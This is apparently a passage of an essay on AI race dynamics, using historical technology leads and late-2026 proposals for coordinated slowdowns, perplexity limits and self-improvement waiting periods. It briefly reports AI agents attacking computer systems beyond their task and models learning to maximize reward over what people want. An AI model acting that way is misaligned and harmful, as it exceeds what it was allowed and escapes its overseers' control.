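Britain's textile industry is a good test of how long a leader can stop rivals from copying. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered cotton-spinning machine. Parliament banned exports of textile machinery in 1774, and it already forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad. But by 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had opened a mill near Düsseldorf with copied machines. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, emigrated in 1789 and had similar machines running in Rhode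 Island the next year. In this technology, Britain was about 15 years ahead of Germany and 21 years ahead of the United States.

Britain's wider industrial lead lasted longer, because a country needed coal, capital and skilled workers as well as machines. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 4% in 1800 to 23% in 1880. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900.

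Kokotajlo accepts that Britain failed to hoard its inventions, but argues that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. He is more interested in what a country could have done with a 30-year lead. To compare armed forces from different dates, he borrows the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He estimates that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country had at least that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thinks that if all of Germany in 1939 had gone back to 1910, it would probably have beaten everyone.

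*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for domination during much of earlier history. It infers that the lead needed gets shorter as progress speeds up. This is plausible but untested, because no great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others.

One of Kokotajlo's own examples shows the difficulty. He notes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But no country got to fight an 1850 fleet with an 1860 one. France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship, *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain launched the larger *Warrior* 13 months later.

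A technological lead did matter against countries that were far behind. Britain easily defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, partly with steam-powered gunboats. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review argues that the European powers together came close to dominating the world. AI could produce a similar pattern, with a few developers or states nearly level at the front and everyone else far behind.

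Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and has not investigated these claims in detail. He also says he is somewhat confused, because his corrected model implies that leads shrink as progress speeds up, but he thinks power has become more and more concentrated over history.

AI differs most from this case in how it can be copied. Slater had to cross an ocean and rebuild the machines from memory, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights in hours. But the weights may be easier to guard, because a company can keep them on its own servers, while Britain's machines stood in mills across the country.

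### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain had far more battleships than any rival when it completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, after 14 months of work. The ship could fire eight heavy guns to one side, twice as many as other battleships, and its turbines could sustain almost 21 knots. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), the design made all other battleships obsolete. Britain's large lead in older ships now counted for much less, and it led in the new type by a single ship.

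Sandhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that building HMS *Dreadnought* eliminated Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. Critics blamed Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy. In his defence, the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning similar ships. Japan had started one five months before Britain did, but did not have enough heavy guns to finish it as designed. If another country was about to make the British fleet obsolete, Britain was better off doing it first.

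Fisher may not have wanted a new battleship race. Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher built the ship to demonstrate new technology. Fisher hoped to save money by relying on submarines and on fast, lightly armoured cruisers with heavy guns. The navy's budget for 1905–06 accordingly included four armoured cruisers and only one battleship. But the navy was attached to its old strategy and kept building battleships.

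Germany's navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships of the new kind a year, and a second law in 1908 raised this to four. The first German dreadnought entered service in October 1909, 34 months after the British one. By then Germany had nearly caught up in ships built or under construction:

| Year | British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers | German | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|
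| 1909 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1910 | 22 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 1914 | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |

Britain recovered quickly because it had more money and shipyards. Its government ordered eight ships instead of four after a public scare that Germany was secretly building faster. The scare came partly from a report of an extra German battleship, but a shipbuilder had just asked for an early contract so that it wouldn't have to lay off workers.

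1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) argues that the race was "decided almost as soon as it started", because Britain could raise taxes to pay for its ships and Germany struggled to do so. It also warns against treating this race as the model for all arms races. Britain was also building ships to counter other possible enemies, and many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany mattered less to the navy's plans than earlier accounts claimed.

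*Dreadnought* reduced the value of Britain's existing ships, but Britain could still build new ones. If a new training method made today's AI models obsolete, the developer with the most chips might likewise recover by training new models. But Britain had time to respond because it could count the battleships in its rivals' shipyards, and each took a year or more to build. A rival AI developer could test a new algorithm in secret on chips it already had, and a short take-off might end before the leader found out.

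### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. No other modern case comes closer to a real lead in a decisive weapon.

Espionage helped end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But the Soviets still needed scarce uranium and reactors to turn it into plutonium. Kokotajlo uses the four-year delay between the first American and Soviet bombs as evidence that a leader can stay ahead even after being infiltrated. For AI, the equivalent would be a follower that stole the leader's methods but lacked the chips to use them.

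American intelligence also misjudged how long the lead would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into domination, partly because it had only nine bombs at the end of 1946 and 50 at the end of 1948. In May 1949, a military review of plans to bomb 70 Soviet cities concluded that the attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. American leaders had also just sent most of their army home, and few of them wanted another war. The monopoly didn't even prevent Stalin from blockading West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948.

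This case shows that a lead in one weapon may not be enough without sufficient numbers of it, other military forces and the will to use it. It doesn't show that a different government, or a United States with 1,000 bombs, would also have held back.

A developer could run thousands of copies of a new AI system as soon as it worked, which could remove the problem of numbers. A four-year lead would also be enormous in a fast take-off. But a leader that needed missile defences or drones would face the same delay as the United States did in 1946.

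### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States believed it was losing a race in which it was ahead. The Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite two months later. The following year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, American analysts had cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four.

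The United States overestimated the Soviet missile force for several reasons. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

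The build-up continued after the false estimate was corrected, so the estimate was not the only thing driving the race. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its force in response and had more ICBMs than the United States by 1970.

In the race models, whatever rivals know about each other is correct. The missile gap shows a further danger, that a leader may race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. A fast take-off makes this danger worse because it leaves less time to correct the mistake. Correcting the 1958 estimate took about three years, which is longer than the whole take-off lasts in many forecasts.

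AI rivals know more about each other than the Cold War superpowers did in some ways, and less in others. Anyone can test a public AI model, while no American could test a Soviet missile. Satellite images can show data centres, but they can't show an unreleased model or how much research it is doing.

### Leading-edge chips

Around 2001, roughly two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips, then the 130-nanometre generation. Eight generations later, in 2018, only Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel were still trying to make the most advanced ones. The number of competitors had fallen by an average of about 23% per generation.

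Chipmakers stopped competing at the leading edge mainly because of cost. A leading-edge factory cost about $2 billion around 2000 and closer to $20 billion two decades later. If the industry earns $60 billion a year to spend on staying at the front, and each company needs $5 billion, there is room for 12 companies. If the cost then doubles each generation while earnings grow by 50%, there is room for nine companies after one generation and six after two. GlobalFoundries left the leading edge in August 2018, when it stopped work on 7-nanometre chips, but it still makes older kinds on a large scale.

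Having fewer competitors did not make the leader safe. Intel had led the industry for decades, but it started mass production of its 10-nanometre chips about three years late, and TSMC overtook it in the meantime. Rising costs can therefore keep new companies out without determining which of the remaining ones will win.

The cost of competing in AI is rising much faster than it ever did in chipmaking, but so far AI sales have grown about as fast as costs. If the leading developers' costs kept quadrupling every year while sales only doubled, the number of developers that sales could support would halve every year. By comparison, chipmakers took 17 years to go from two dozen competitors to three.

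Chipmakers also have no equivalent of distillation, which lets AI developers follow a leader cheaply. No company can make an advanced chip by studying a rival's finished product, and the most advanced factories all need machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML.

### How common sudden jumps are

The atomic bomb and the ICBM were sudden improvements on what came before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how common such jumps are. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and Kokotajlo co-wrote the study.

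The researchers began with technologies that they or others thought might have jumped, then looked for historical data. They measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier pace. Suppose a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier pace but took only five, so the jump was 95 years ahead of the trend. A "large" jump is at least 100 years ahead, and a "robust" one is a clear break from a trend that was easy to extrapolate.

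They studied 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. These are five of them:

| Event | What improved | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
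| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| ICBM, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as an upper limit for technology in general, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by using 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Its author judged that 12 of them had a "big" jump and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. That gives four out of 50, or roughly 10% after rounding. These were quick personal judgements, based mostly on encyclopedia articles.

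A jump on one measure may have little practical importance. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. The atomic bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

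The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Some jumps came from gradual progress that had little visible effect until it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. When they did, they crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Similarly, an AI that could do nearly every part of a research project might seem to make little difference until it could do the last part.

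Jumps often came with lasting changes in pace. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a developer that made a sudden advance might also improve faster afterwards. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

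AI Impacts measured improvements in the world's best technology, not one competitor's lead over another. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, yet the Soviet Union matched it in just over four years. The ICBM was about 500 years ahead, but the United States flew one over its full range 15 months after the Soviet test. A sudden advance can therefore create a huge capability gap but only a short lead in time.

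### How far these cases can support a forecast

Only three of the races involved a state whose lead might plausibly have brought domination: industrial Britain, Britain after *Dreadnought*, and the United States in 1945. None of these leads did. If each had had an even chance of bringing domination, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that none would. The record is therefore compatible with almost any view except that a large lead is nearly certain to bring domination.

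The cases are not a fair sample either. Writers on AI return to the bomb and the dreadnought because they are dramatic and well documented. They seldom discuss technologies in which a leader stayed ahead quietly or nobody tried to compete. Choosing different cases could also change the apparent trend. Rivals took about 15 years to copy the water frame, just under three to match *Dreadnought*, four to match the bomb and 15 months to match the ICBM. The times generally got shorter, but four cases are too few to tell whether this is because copying speeds up along with technology, as Kokotajlo's corrected model would predict, or because the followers tried much harder in the later races.

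Past races are more useful for disproving general claims than for estimating how likely an outcome is with AI. They show that a leader can lose its advantage by improving its own product, and that a monopoly on a powerful weapon need not bring control over other states.

Even with a larger sample, forecasts for AI depend mostly on judgement. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump. It raises the figure to 30% for AI, but states that it has no principled method for this adjustment. The post also suggests that its estimates might apply only while humans do the research. In an intelligence explosion, AI would take over the research, and no earlier technology race shows what happens in that case.

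## Whether rivals can slow down together

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for AI progress to slow down while their companies kept releasing stronger models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement that a slowdown might be necessary, but also that no company could risk slowing down alone. A developer that wants more time for safety can use up its own lead, agree on limits with its rivals, or hope that governments deter one another from racing, but a fast take-off makes all three harder.

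### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader stops improving its models and puts everyone to work on safety, it has three months before the rival catches up. If it slows to half speed instead, the rival takes six months to catch up. But in that time the leader makes progress that would have taken three months at full speed, so slowing down still gains it only three months.

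A leader that stops with a three-month lead may gain less than three months. A rival that finds a way to work 50% faster catches up in two months, and one that steals the leader's model catches up as soon as it can get the model running. A rival that relies on copying may take longer, as in Gan's model, because there is less to copy once the leader has stopped.

In late 2026, the leading AI developers were not far enough ahead of their rivals to give safety researchers the time they wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were nearly level on public tests, so none of them could pause for a year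 without falling behind. Even a joint pause would have had to be short, because Chinese developers had been only about seven months behind on average.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even a two-year slowdown would be too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

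When developers share or copy most advances, faster progress shortens the leader's head start, so the leader may be only weeks ahead when its systems most need testing. AI could make those weeks more productive by doing safety research. OpenAI hopes for this but says it can't assume that safety will keep pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*.

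Amodei also sees a lead as a way to influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in these practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that raising others to that level is worth the acceleration. A short take-off also wouldn't leave time for influence through recruitment.

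Anthropic has started to give up a little of its lead. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

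Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughably short. He assumes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

### The call to slow down

Proposals for a joint slowdown go back several years. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that when one developer's model failed tests for dangerous abilities, the other developers should pause related work too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

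On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that methods for aligning and monitoring AI were still too weak for companies to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted mandatory standards to replace voluntary commitments.

Amodei's first essay followed that month. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

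Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, although Amodei insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

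The White House responded with a weaker accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

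### A limit measured by perplexity

Developers can't agree on a limit without something to measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, researchers show the model text that it hasn't trained on and note the probability, p, that it gave to each token that really did come next. They then average the logarithms over all N tokens and change the sign:

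log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Perplexity is e raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text, and these are the levels that Pachocki describes, with perplexity calculated on the assumption that he uses natural logarithms:

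| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki can't predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would have to say in advance what "well enough" means. He thinks AI could rapidly produce many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that safety research would keep up.

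On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. At the first limit, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the AI. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

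### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's figures and arguing that perplexity isn't enough. Much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can leave perplexity unchanged. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

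| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress of those years.

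Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure once it became a target. A developer close to the limit might, for example, leave out training text that resembled the test to make its model look weaker than it was. A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

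He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Altman and Brockman also wanted to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out later training.

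Perplexity still has an advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A compute limit at that level would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

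### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's second essay, also from 30 November, outlines a law that would limit the self-improvement loop directly. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rod, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. A regulator could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

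In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time. The loop could run at most about six times a year with a 60-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. That rules out a finite-time singularity, but progress could still be very fast because each round could bring a large gain. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait.

Over Häggström's six generations, these longer waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The actual delay would be shorter if developers made good use of the older model in the meantime. Amodei thinks such rules must be compulsory, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

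### What inspectors would have to check

A shared limit has to cover models that haven't been released to the public. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the newest was significantly more capable than Fable 5.2. Inspectors would need to know which models exist and how capable they are. To enforce a waiting period, they would also need to know what each model was working on. And they would have to find any chips being used for a second project elsewhere.

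Chips are the easiest of these to count. AI itself is much harder to count, and Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Better algorithms also make a secret project easier to hide by reducing the number of chips it needs.

Amodei's solution for companies is to embed evaluators in them. Like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, these evaluators could watch how a developer trains its models instead of testing only the finished product. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. But evaluators must also be free to report what they find, and Anthropic's redactions kept much of METR's evidence from the public. An agreement with China would be harder, because each government would have to let the other learn about its most valuable technology.

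The faster the take-off, the faster inspectors have to work. Suppose they need a month to notice that a developer has broken a limit. At today's pace, the developer gains a month of progress before anyone responds. If progress were ten times faster, it would gain what now takes ten months, and inspectors would have to catch it within three days to keep the gain to a month of progress at today's pace.

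A shared limit also makes cheating more valuable. Developers that obey it end up at about the same level, so the first to cross it takes the lead immediately. In RAND's repeated game, the threat to resume racing can sustain restraint, but if the lead could become decisive within weeks, rivals would resume too late. An agreement therefore has a better chance of working if rivals set up inspections before take-off speeds up.

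### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on limits might still hold back for fear of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying and secretly damaging training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and finally to missiles. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. To reduce the danger of war, they propose that states make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

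Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. A bid for AI dominance could be harder to recognize, because it could use the same chips, buildings and staff as ordinary research. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance a rival is making such a bid is 5%, and that spies would raise the alarm in 90% of real cases but also in 10% of innocent ones. Then about two-thirds of alarms would be false. Whenever real bids are rare, even fairly good intelligence produces many false alarms.

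Deterrence may work best at a moderate take-off speed. If a state needs three months to notice a rival's bid for dominance, confirm it and decide what to do, it could interrupt a two-year take-off but not a three-month one. In a fast take-off, fear of reacting too late might lead the state to strike early on weak evidence. In a take-off lasting decades, perhaps no single step would seem worth the risk of war. Sabotage may only delay the developer, since it could keep copies of its model elsewhere.

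Even a secret cyberattack could escalate. Rendall and colleagues describe how one side might enter a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised, so both sides would expect to win. They also worry that weaker states might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others, but they still see carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing. The threat of sabotage might even help an agreement by giving states a reason to accept inspections that would clear them of suspicion.

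### The case against slowing down

Amodei opposes a complete pause mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Not every American company wants to slow down either. The Los Angeles Times article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge the dangers of self-improvement, while Elon Musk seems more eager to continue. If only the most careful developers slowed down, the others might determine how fast AI advances.

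Lifland would take a greater risk to get an agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, American restraint would do less harm than Amodei fears. But a pause would shrink the American lead before anyone knew whether China would agree.

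Slowing the leaders might also help attackers. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Brockman describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to prepare. If leaders slowed down but followers did not, defenders would have less of an advantage when the window closed. But followers that rely on copying would slow down too, and defenders would have more time to fix weaknesses already found with existing models.

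Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more abrupt by building up an overhang, which is possible progress that developers haven't used yet, such as idle chips or undiscovered algorithms. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats AI ability as depending on money, hardware and software, and assumes that take-off starts when their combined contribution reaches a fixed level. If a pause held back only software, developers would reach that level with more money and better hardware. Many software improvements would still be undiscovered, and the larger stock of chips could run more AI systems to search for them.

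The model's author simulated faster investment rather than a pause, but expects both to have similar effects because both leave more software progress for later. When investment grows three times as fast before take-off, the maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 tenfold improvements a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author chose some values arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the post and says it may be wrong in important ways.

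The size of this overhang depends largely on what the pause covers. It would be smaller if an agreement also restricted chips, and companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use. Governments could raise a limit gradually so that developers didn't use the whole overhang at once. Unlike a pause before take-off, a waiting period would slow the self-improvement loop during take-off. The model also leaves out the safety research people could do with the extra time, which is the main reason for slowing down.

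### Talks and bills in December 2026

The United States and China had taken only a small step towards joint limits by early December 2026. In September the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline could help stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. The two governments had not agreed on any limit to the pace of AI development or any way to inspect each other's projects.

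American proposals range from limiting the pace of AI development to banning superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helps run, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei's outline is milder than either, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones.

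None of these proposals was law in December. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that the old one didn't pass. A federal law could make every American developer slow down together, so that none would fall behind its American rivals by slowing down alone. It would affect Chinese developers only indirectly, for example by restricting their access to American chips and data centres. If Pachocki is right that AI could transform pretraining research in 2027, Congress may have less than a year to act before the pace of AI development changes again.
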